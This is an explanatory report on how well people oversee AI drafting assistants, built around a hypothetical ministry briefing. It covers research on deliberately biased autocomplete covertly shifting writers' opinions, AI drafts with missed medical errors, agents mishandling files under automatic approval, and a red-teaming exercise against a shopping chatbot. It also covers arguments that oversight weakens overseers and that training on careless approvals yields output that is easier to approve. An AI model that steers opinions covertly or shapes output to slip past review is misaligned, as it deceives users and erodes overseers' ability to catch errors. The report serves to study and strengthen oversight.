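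The AI team finished in two hours, and the human staff took about five. Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding slides that relied heavily on graphics. They considered its problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. But the brief lacked elements such as risk assessments. They attributed these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions.

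The brief agent could not have gone back to the orders to look for missing risks, and neither could a commander who read only the slides. Omissions from the proposed criteria matter too, because a commander later uses the criteria to compare options. Leaving out a criterion could favour a particular option before anyone has written the options down.

The article describes a single exercise and does not explain how it arrived at the percentages. Because the human brief was the standard, the score also ignores anything that both teams missed. The article acknowledges that polished AI text can hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would have argued about. It proposes human validation, but reviewers would have to read the original orders to catch an omission like the missing risks.

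The exercise ended with a brief that someone could review. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* describes a proposal with no such endpoint, the Adaptive Staff Model, which a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington developed. In this model, AI agents use doctrine, history and live data to revise plans continuously. Planning is "ongoing and never complete", and the commander receives a menu of options to consider, refine and enact. The team tested the model on three scenarios (a blockade, missile strikes and an invasion) and concluded that it outperformed the alternatives.

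People stay involved throughout, and continuous revision makes sense when a battle can change within an hour. But a commander who studies five options at nine o'clock and chooses one at eleven may be relying on an outdated check, like the official who verified a sentence on Tuesday. The staff could freeze the list of options at a fixed time, as the ministry in effect does on Friday afternoon, but would lose some of the speed that makes the model attractive. The article's author, a reserve army officer who led the research, concedes that models can be biased or too general, and that many untrained users treat them as a substitute for critical thinking.

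### Experiments on writers' opinions

The ministry's two officials read the assistant's draft while still forming their own views. Researchers have studied this kind of influence mainly with autocomplete tools, which suggest the next words as a person types.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side or the other. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

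Their opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which are small effects by the usual conventions. Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

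Several of the same researchers, with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University as lead author, followed this up in *Science Advances* in 2026 with two experiments involving 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions in favour of testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with a control group. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

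Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the AI's suggested words. A perfect tagging system would have marked every word of their essays as human.

The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some were told that the tool was biased before they wrote and others right after, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

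Warnings have worked in a different setting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment from December 2025 and January 2026 in which ChatGPT was used to try to change the views of 2,144 Americans on economic questions where they disagreed with most economists. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. This warning could have worked where the autocomplete warnings did not because participants knew they were in a discussion, whereas autocomplete suggestions appear in the middle of a person's own sentence, or because it gave participants a partisan reason to resist.

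In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how an AI assistant's suggestions influence people's thinking. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, using a replay of each session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Many interviewees were still forming their own idea when a suggestion appeared, and they then considered whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than thinking of something else.

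In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. Counting only the words that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, these ratios correspond to about 50% and 29%. The researchers caution that their work is not strictly causal.

The interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but, as the researchers point out, they "could not choose which AI ideas they saw". The senior official with her three options on Friday is in much the same position. Bhat and colleagues compare the effect to agenda-setting in the news, where editors may have much more influence over which subjects people think about than over their opinions.

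All these writing assistants were deliberately biased, and their users were paid volunteers writing short opinion pieces. The follow-up experiments measured only short-term effects. An ordinary office assistant isn't designed to favour one side, so it would presumably push users less consistently in one direction. But an official may read the same assistant's drafts every week, and because the draft already exists when she starts work, she has less reason to form her own view first.

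### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions from incomplete and conflicting evidence, so their choice of sources, framing and wording matters a great deal. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, outlined a plan to put AI "coworkers" into the agency's analytic platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, they will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. They will also help sort material and flag trends for analysts to review. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that every analytic platform should have them within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage whole teams of AI agents within a decade.

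Ellis said of the CIA's AI coworkers, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts". GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a fuller version of the Defense One article, adds that people will remain part of the process. But Ellis also announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, which Semafor describes as written with no human involvement.

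Key judgements are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and a busy reader may not read much further. Whoever drafts them must decide which conclusions matter most and how confident to sound. Flagging trends also affects what analysts examine. An assistant probably can't do these jobs without doing some of the analysis.

Ellis's assurance could still hold in a narrower sense if analysts reach their own conclusions first and use the assistant to express them. Checking drafts against the agency's standards might restore caution that an earlier edit had removed. None of the three news reports gives evidence of how analysts use the drafts in practice.

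In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (*Studies in Intelligence*, June 2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that earlier technology mainly changed what went into analysis, through better sensors and more data, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI, in her account, becomes "a co-author of analytic reasoning". The CIA publishes the journal, but the views are Pfaff's own, not the government's.

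Pfaff places much of this influence before the analysis, when analysts frame a problem and work out possible approaches. Human colleagues influence one another in the same way, but a model, she writes, can re-enter the reasoning repeatedly "with consistency, memory, and scale", so it affects how an analyst's reasoning develops over time as well as single judgements. A background assistant that rereads and revises a draft six times a day closely fits this description.

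Pfaff also says that AI cannot think, so she and Ellis disagree less about the software than about its effect on analysts. Her argument rests largely on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking is spread across people, tools and their surroundings. She gives no example of an AI's framing changing an intelligence assessment. The writing experiments give her argument some support, but professional analysts may be harder to sway than people writing a short essay.

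### Testing Pfaff's recommendations

Pfaff makes five recommendations to intelligence agencies:

1. Separate AI contributions from human input, and describe the prompts used.
2. Require ways of expressing dissent, along with devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured analytic techniques.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that the tools do not all push analysts towards the same answer.
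4. Train analysts to understand the limitations of AI and to evaluate its output critically.
5. Use audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews to examine when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

Separating AI from human input works best for text that an assistant wrote and nobody has since changed. In the ministry's briefing, it would identify the four sentences from pass 20. A careful version could also show that pass 17 deleted a word. But the option of waiting for the last hospitals would not appear as either AI or human input, because nobody wrote it down. The separation would also miss any idea that an official took from the assistant's draft and put into her own words.

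Describing the prompts is more useful with a chatbot than with a background assistant. If an analyst asks a chatbot for three reasons why waiting times have fallen, her prompt shows she assumed they had fallen. The ministry's assistant may have only a standing instruction, such as "keep the briefing current", which is the same for all 30 passes. The material it reads differs from pass to pass, so the activity log would need to record that as well.

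Devil's advocacy seems better for finding a missing option. A colleague who has to argue against closing the clinics might well suggest another month's funding, especially if she works from the hospitals' figures instead of the briefing. Using several models gives less protection than it might seem. If they all read the regional office's report, they will find the same false confirmation. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested also leaned towards greater certainty.

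Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, which suggests that training people to use AI may not work well either, although a proper course would involve far more than a warning. After-action reviews usually follow a visible failure. If the minister closes the clinics and nothing goes badly wrong, nobody may ever ask whether a better option was missing from the list.

The senior official could write down the question and her own list of options on Monday morning, before the first pass. On Friday she could compare them with the assistant's version, and if her list included waiting for the last hospitals, she would see that this option was missing. The interviews in *Reactive Writers* suggest this step, though Bhat and colleagues did not test it.

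## Why human review catches less as drafts keep coming

The senior official has 20 minutes on Friday, no matter how often the assistant has run. If it had made ten passes that week, she could give 30 seconds to each of its 40 changes. After 30 passes, she has ten seconds for each of 120 changes, which is long enough to read a sentence but not to check it against the hospitals' figures.

Volume is the easiest cause of weak review to calculate, but other causes would remain even if the reviewer had the whole afternoon. She may not know what the assistant read. Seeing a finished draft may bias her judgement towards it, or she may trust it because software produced it. She may be tired of approving things, and after a few years of reviewing drafts instead of writing them, she may be less able to spot a bad one. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

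### Twenty minutes for 120 changes

She could check fewer changes, but check them properly. If she picks 12 of the 120 at random, she has 100 seconds for each and a 10% chance of including the change from pass 17. If three changes that week mattered, she would have about a 27% chance of seeing at least one and less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing all three. If the assistant ran twice as often, her chance of seeing a given change would fall to 5%.

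The finished text has only 60 sentences, so reading it alone takes less time. But a sentence like "Waiting times have fallen in most regions" reads well and gives a reviewer no reason to stop and check it.

Some of the added drafts may be useless. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted to patients' messages. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to review.

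Software could instead rank the 120 changes by consequence, so that the official checks the top 12. If the software places 70% of important changes in the top 12, she has a 70% chance of seeing the change from pass 17, compared with 10% if she checks 12 at random. Any ranking that places more than 10% of important changes in the top 12 is better than a random sample.

Ranking edits by consequence assumes that the software can identify which edits matter. Deleting "may" removes three letters, so a ranking by size would put that edit near the bottom. To rank it higher, the software would have to detect that the minister's decision about the clinics depends on that sentence. Software that picks the important decisions out of long logs needs a similar ability.

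For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter here because each one would take up one of the official's 12 places. Finding errors in a paper is also a different task from ranking edits, so 71% is at best a rough guide here.

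Ranking the ministry's 120 changes would not bring up the missing option of waiting for the last hospitals either.

A ranking may also lead the official to assume that the other 108 changes are safe. She could instead check the top nine and three picked at random from the remaining 111. Each of the 111 would have less than a 3% chance of being checked in any one week. But after 50 briefings she would have checked 150 changes that the software had ranked as unimportant, and would have a fair idea of how often the ranking was wrong.

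*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce the number of agent actions, such as running a command, that a person has to approve. Screening by risk is the only one whose proponents claim both low fatigue and high security, and the only one that no production system uses.

### Missing context and finished drafts

An official who had written the briefing herself would know which hospitals had yet to report, but the senior official knows only if someone tells her or the draft mentions it.

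*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) gives a small example of the problem. Beginners edited AI drafts of audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. One draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail from the video's YouTube description. The AI had received that description, but the editing screen did not show it, so the editors could not see where the detail came from. Most editors also left some subtle errors in place, and errors about where things were on the screen were harder to spot.

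Even a reviewer with all the sources may stay too close to the draft because of anchoring, the tendency for people's later judgements to stay near the first piece of information they see. Unlike automation bias, anchoring can happen when that information comes from anyone, including a colleague. Researchers can test for it by changing the order in which people see information.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to judge Amazon products. Everyone first saw the product description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by the reviews themselves, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. Participants rated the product after each step. The AI summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more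 helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more.

The reviews could still change dog-leash shoppers' minds after a summary had anchored them. Reviewing a briefing is a very different task, but if this also holds for office documents, the senior official would benefit from opening the hospitals' figures even after reading the draft, though she would benefit more from opening them first.

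Time pressure seems to make anchoring worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw an AI's recommendation and then assessed the case again. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own answer and 1 means adopting the AI's, they averaged 0.51, and they moved further towards the AI's answer under time pressure. Moving halfway towards good advice is sensible, so the average measures the AI's influence rather than the experts' errors. But the time-pressure result suggests that giving the official more changes to review in the same 20 minutes could make her check fewer of them and judge each one less independently.

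The size of people's edits is harder to interpret. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors' edits were about 63 characters smaller on average for AI-written abstracts than for human-written ones. The authors may have been anchored by the AI's draft, or the AI-written abstracts may have needed less work.

### Trusting the suggestion, and tiring of the question

To measure automation bias, researchers have to give people wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

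| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. This suggests that people who can do a task well may do it badly after seeing a wrong answer. The system was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the figures do not show how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

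Approval fatigue sets in when people have received so many similar requests that they stop reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore come from habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, as the study points out.

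*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do to the files, so the user could not have made an informed choice. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

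These findings concern coding agents, which pause for approval. The ministry's assistant edits sentences without pausing for approval, so fatigue would set in on Friday, when the official accepts or rejects the tracked changes one at a time. After 60 harmless changes, she may well accept the next one without reading it.

Fatigue may not fully explain quick approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where their attention was useful. The data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

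### Two experiments on reviewing AI drafts

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use AI help when their job is to find faults. Seventy-one students at an American university looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Most had never done such work. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI tools, and about half did the assisted session first.

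One tool suggested questions that might make the chatbot fail. A second, the Detector, read the conversation and flagged possible failures, giving each a category and a risk level. The third drafted the report. The students could change or reject anything the tools produced.

The average share of attempts that students judged successful rose from 4.0% without AI help to 14.2% with it. Students also tried a wider range of approaches, but they submitted 150 of the 160 generated reports unedited. The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted sessions. The students' category matched the Detector's in 264 of those (96%), and their severity rating matched in 81%. One student said of working with the AI that "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

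We can't tell from the 96% agreement whether the students copied the Detector's mistakes, because Park and colleagues had no independent judgement of the conversations. If the Detector chose the right category 96% of the time, a student who judged every exchange perfectly would agree with it 96% of the time. If it was right only 60% of the time, the same agreement would mean that students had accepted many wrong categories. Likewise, the unedited reports may have been accurate, or the students may have had little reason to polish them in a 12-minute class exercise.

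The students counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, although the Detector had flagged 275. Apparently they often kept its category while rejecting or ignoring its finding that the chatbot had failed. This makes the 96% even harder to interpret, because a matching label may not mean that the student agreed with the finding.

Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations again without knowing which sessions had AI help. Researchers could also use drafts whose errors they already know.

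Biro and colleagues did this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
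- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts and missed the errors in 66.6% of them on average, or about 53 of 80. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

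Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, a more accurate assistant would make fewer errors, but each one could be harder to catch.

The patients were fictitious, and four errors are a small sample. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have made similar mistakes writing alone. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence about failed review than the student experiment, because the drafts were known to contain errors. If the ministry's official also missed two thirds of the errors she looked at, a random check of 12 changes would have about a 3% chance of catching the error from pass 17.

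Evidence from practice is more encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft in those staff used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Staff were evidently rejecting many of the bad drafts. But some subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failing to recognise that a patient needed to be referred for urgent care. An AI system counted the errors, so it may have missed some too.

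*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The ministry's official lacks the advantage of a doctor who has just spoken the words, because she was not there when the assistant made its changes. *For the record* also says that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

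A randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps move patients from primary care to a specialist, checked whether doctors were adopting the AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had used PreA from those of doctors who had not. The two groups' diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against doctors adopting an occasional wrong detail, which might not alter the overall pattern of the notes.

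### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at oversight by doing it. The position paper, published in August, draws on earlier research and presents no new experiment.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* that as a machine takes over more of a job, the person watching it gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. Mitchell and her co-authors extend this idea to AI agents. Their argument has five main steps, which rest on different kinds of support.

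| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more material than a person can follow | Research on agents and reports from developers who use them |
| Overloaded people take shortcuts | Studies in which users treated fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy |
| People who rely on automation lose skill and awareness | Studies of automation and of AI use in other tasks; early findings about AI agents |
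| Overseers therefore become less able to catch errors | Mostly inference from the earlier steps |
| Developers train new systems on careless approvals, which makes the systems' output easier to approve | Inference; the paper calls this loop "potential" |

The measurements support the third step least well. Some of the studies are of people who used AI to do a task rather than people who reviewed its work. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't show whether someone can find an error. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and regularly test them on drafts with known faults.

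The ministry's senior official probably learned to judge waiting-time figures by preparing briefings herself, and she may keep that skill for years. The two officials under her could find it harder to learn, because the assistant now does much of the drafting that would have taught them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people who are new to a task may never acquire the basic skills. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction about careers that have barely begun.

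The fifth step concerns developers more than the ministry. If a developer treats each approval as a sign that the draft was good, without checking approvals against a better measure of quality, training could unintentionally favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while it is still working. They also say that AI capabilities are changing too fast for people to adjust. The objection has some support, since experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often and so appear to have adapted in at least one respect.

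Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools with clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. But they argue that explanations take attention, which reviewers already lack, and that they can be wrong or anchor a reviewer's judgment. Better software also cannot give a reviewer more time or change what her employer rewards. In the ministry's case, an excellent explanation of all 120 changes would give the official more to read in the same 20 minutes.

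The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. The paper replies that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. It adds that training on people's preferences may not help if people prefer agreeable, confident answers. For the ministry, it is enough to answer that even a well-aligned assistant could misread a hospital's note.

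### When good reviewers hide a weak tool

These arguments concern reviewers who miss errors, but problems can also arise when reviewers catch them. Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing, investigations and safeguarding for more than 17 years, points out in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that a correction usually leaves no trace. The final file therefore looks the same whether the tool was right or a careful person repaired its draft.

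Suppose one assistant makes two serious errors in every 100 briefings and nobody catches them. Another makes 20, and staff fix 18 without reporting them. Both leave two errors in the files, so a ministry that counts only those would consider the assistants equally reliable. If staff then have less time and catch only nine of the 20, the second assistant will leave 11 errors in the files, and the ministry may think the assistant has suddenly got worse.

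Hopkins proposes four safeguards for records that could affect people's rights, services or care:

1. Preserve the source, such as the interview, call or assessment, so that someone can check the summary against it.
2. Preserve the AI's draft as it was before anyone edited it.
3. Make corrections visible, including what the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected. Log the substantial ones as "AI near misses", so that the organisation can see problems that recur across cases.
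4. Link key statements to their sources with timestamps or short references.

He also wants organisations to measure correction burden, or how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft altogether. In the example above, staff make 18 serious corrections per 100 briefings with the second assistant and none with the first, so this measure would show a difference that isn't visible in the files.

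Hopkins's proposals are practical, but he made them in an opinion article and reports no trial of them. His second safeguard is also better suited to a tool that produces one draft than to a background assistant. The ministry's assistant made 30 passes with people editing in between, so there was never a single AI draft to preserve.

Figures suggest that the burden of reviewing drafts can be heavy. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using AI to write consultation notes. Of these, 44% estimated that they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies almost always needed editing when clinicians tried them in practice.

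Corrections can also cancel out the time that drafting saves. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

Many studies measure editing by counting changed characters, which is easy to automate. By that measure, putting "may" back into the ministry's sentence is a trivial correction, while reformatting a table is a large one. Hopkins's categories are better suited to finding dangerous errors, but someone has to decide which corrections were substantial, and that takes time.

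A low correction burden can mean that reviewers are missing errors. The doctors who sent Biro's faulty drafts unchanged would have recorded no corrections. To tell a good assistant from an inattentive reviewer, the ministry would need some drafts with known errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors, which they call canaries, and using missed ones as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. The ministry would also have to make sure that no planted error reached the minister.

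### Redesigning the review

One remedy is to have people form a judgement before they see the draft, so that they have something to compare it with. The senior official could do this by writing down her own question and options on Monday. But judging first does not remove the draft's influence. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also judged first, and the AI still moved them about halfway towards its answer.

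Writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer may work best for people who are sure of that view. An official who knows little about waiting times might write down a weak view and then give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 participants had given an answer that differed from the AI's. The least confident adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. The researchers added this exploratory analysis afterwards and did not control how confident people felt. Confident people can also be wrong to resist the AI.

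In another approach, called evaluative AI, the system lists evidence for and against each possible conclusion without recommending one. In the ministry, the assistant might report that waits are shorter in most of the hospitals' returns, that four hospitals have yet to report and that one has moved 400 patients to another list. The official would then have to decide for herself whether waiting times have fallen.

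*Show me the evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Both can be true, depending on whether people open the sources. The official probably won't open them when she has ten seconds per change. The assistant also chooses which evidence to show, so a one-sided list could mislead her as much as a one-sided conclusion.

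Deliberate friction makes people do some thinking before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

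Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote comments. The researchers counted accepting a faulty draft as overreliance.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants considered the "what if" exercise more helpful, so an organisation that asked its staff to choose might end up with the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating.

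Being asked what the sentence from pass 17 assumes about the hospitals that have not reported could lead the official directly to the problem. But participants in the experiment answered such questions for about an hour, and an official who sees them every Friday for a year may start to click through them like any other prompt. The experiment also gave people a plan to question, whereas the ministry's assistant may change a sentence without showing a plan.

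Fixed review points, where work stops until someone checks it, have the least direct evidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes a related design in which users approve an agent's plan once instead of each step, so they make fewer decisions. But a plan to "update the figures and tighten the prose" would sound harmless, and a user who approved it would not see that the assistant later deleted the word "may". Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all its changes together, but they do not test this either.

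If the ministry official divided her 20 minutes of review into five daily checks, she would have four minutes for each day's 24 changes, which is still ten seconds per change. The gain would come from the timing. A check on Wednesday evening would fall after pass 17 but before pass 20, when the assistant based the minister's options on the firmer wording. If she put "may" back then, she would correct the first error and probably prevent the later ones.

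Running the assistant once a day would help more. If each pass still changed four sentences, five passes would make 20 changes, and a random check of 12 would have a 60% chance of including the one that mattered. A daily pass would probably change more than four sentences, though, because more news would have arrived since the previous pass.

The ministry could stop the assistant from changing sentences that an official has approved, so that Wednesday's check is still valid on Friday. The assistant would then need a way to propose changes when new figures arrive.

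## What an activity log must record, and what products record now

Anyone who checks pass 17, whether the senior official on Friday or an auditor the following March, needs to know what the assistant did and what information it had at the time. Nobody was watching, so the only direct evidence is what the software recorded as it worked. An activity log is a time-ordered record of an assistant's triggers, inputs, actions and outputs. Microsoft and Anthropic already give administrators logs that contain much of what an auditor would want, but coverage is weakest for scheduled work that nobody prompts.

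### One entry, for pass 17

A log should contain the information needed to answer the questions that someone will later ask. The table lists each question with a field that would answer it and the entry the ministry's assistant might have written for pass 17. In this example, the briefing is for the week of 7 September 2026, and the passes run every 90 minutes from 08:00.

| Auditor's question | Field | Entry for pass 17 |
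|---|---|---|
| What started the pass? | Trigger | Schedule, Wednesday 9 September, 14:00 |
| What had someone told the assistant to do? | Instruction in force | "Keep the briefing current", version 3, saved on 1 September |
| Which software did the work? | Model and version | Model M, release of 20 August |
| What did it read? | Sources, with versions | Returns from 36 of 40 hospitals; 11 emails; the draft as it stood at 14:00; an official's comment, "Plainer language here, please" |
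| What did it carry over from earlier work? | Memory used | Note of 2 September: "The team likes short sentences" |
| What steps did it take? | Tool calls | Searched the mail for "waiting times"; opened 36 returns; saved the draft |
| What changed? | Text before and after | Sentence 12: "may have fallen" became "have fallen"; three other sentences, in full |
| Who allowed it? | Approval | Nobody; standing permission to edit the draft |
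| Who acted, and for whom? | Identity | The assistant's own account, for the waiting-times team |

From this entry, the auditor can rule out one innocent explanation, that the assistant deleted "may" because the figures were complete. Four hospitals had not reported by 14:00. She can also see that the comment, the note in memory or the standing instruction might have prompted the deletion, but she can't tell from the entry which of them did. The log could have a field in which the model explains each edit, but the model would generate that explanation too, and it could be plausible without giving the real cause.

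For each source it lists, the log has to keep a copy of what the assistant read or point to a stored version, because hospitals correct their returns and a file name alone doesn't identify the version. The log also has to record the assistant's searches. If the large hospital's note about moving 400 patients is missing from the sources, the search terms may help explain why, because an assistant that searched for "waiting times" could easily miss a note headed "List transfer".

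Jacob Dale of Docusign, which sells software for electronic agreements, proposes something similar for American state registries in a paper for the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS). He wants each filing to have a separate, machine-readable file that records an agent's inputs, its outputs and the human decisions, but not the model's internal workings. He argues that auditors and courts want to know what information went in, how it changed and who finalised the transaction. The log need not capture every mouse click. Deciding what to leave out is easier for a form with fixed boxes than for a briefing, where any of 60 sentences may matter later.

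### PROV and OpenTelemetry

The ministry could use an existing format instead of inventing its own. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model of provenance. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a sentence. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect the three types, and most of the entry for pass 17 translates directly into PROV.

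| PROV relation | In the ministry's log |
|---|---|
| used | Pass 17 used the 36 returns, the comment and the earlier draft |
| wasGeneratedBy | The new sentence 12 came from pass 17 |
| wasDerivedFrom | The new sentence 12 came from the old sentence 12 |
| wasAssociatedWith | The assistant carried out pass 17, with the standing instruction as its plan |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The assistant acted for the waiting-times team |

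Software can follow a chain of derivations, which would help with claims that re-enter a draft. If the official's email, the regional office's report and the briefing all carried derivation records, a query would trace the briefing's apparent second source back to the sentence from pass 17. But this would require the official and the regional office to record what they copied, which people seldom do.

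OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does and sending those records to a monitoring system. It represents a job as a trace, which consists of timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI, still marked as in development at the end of 2025, give common names to steps such as calling a model, invoking an agent or running a tool. They also name details such as the model that answered and the agent's identifier. Recording the instructions and messages themselves is optional, because they can be long and sensitive.

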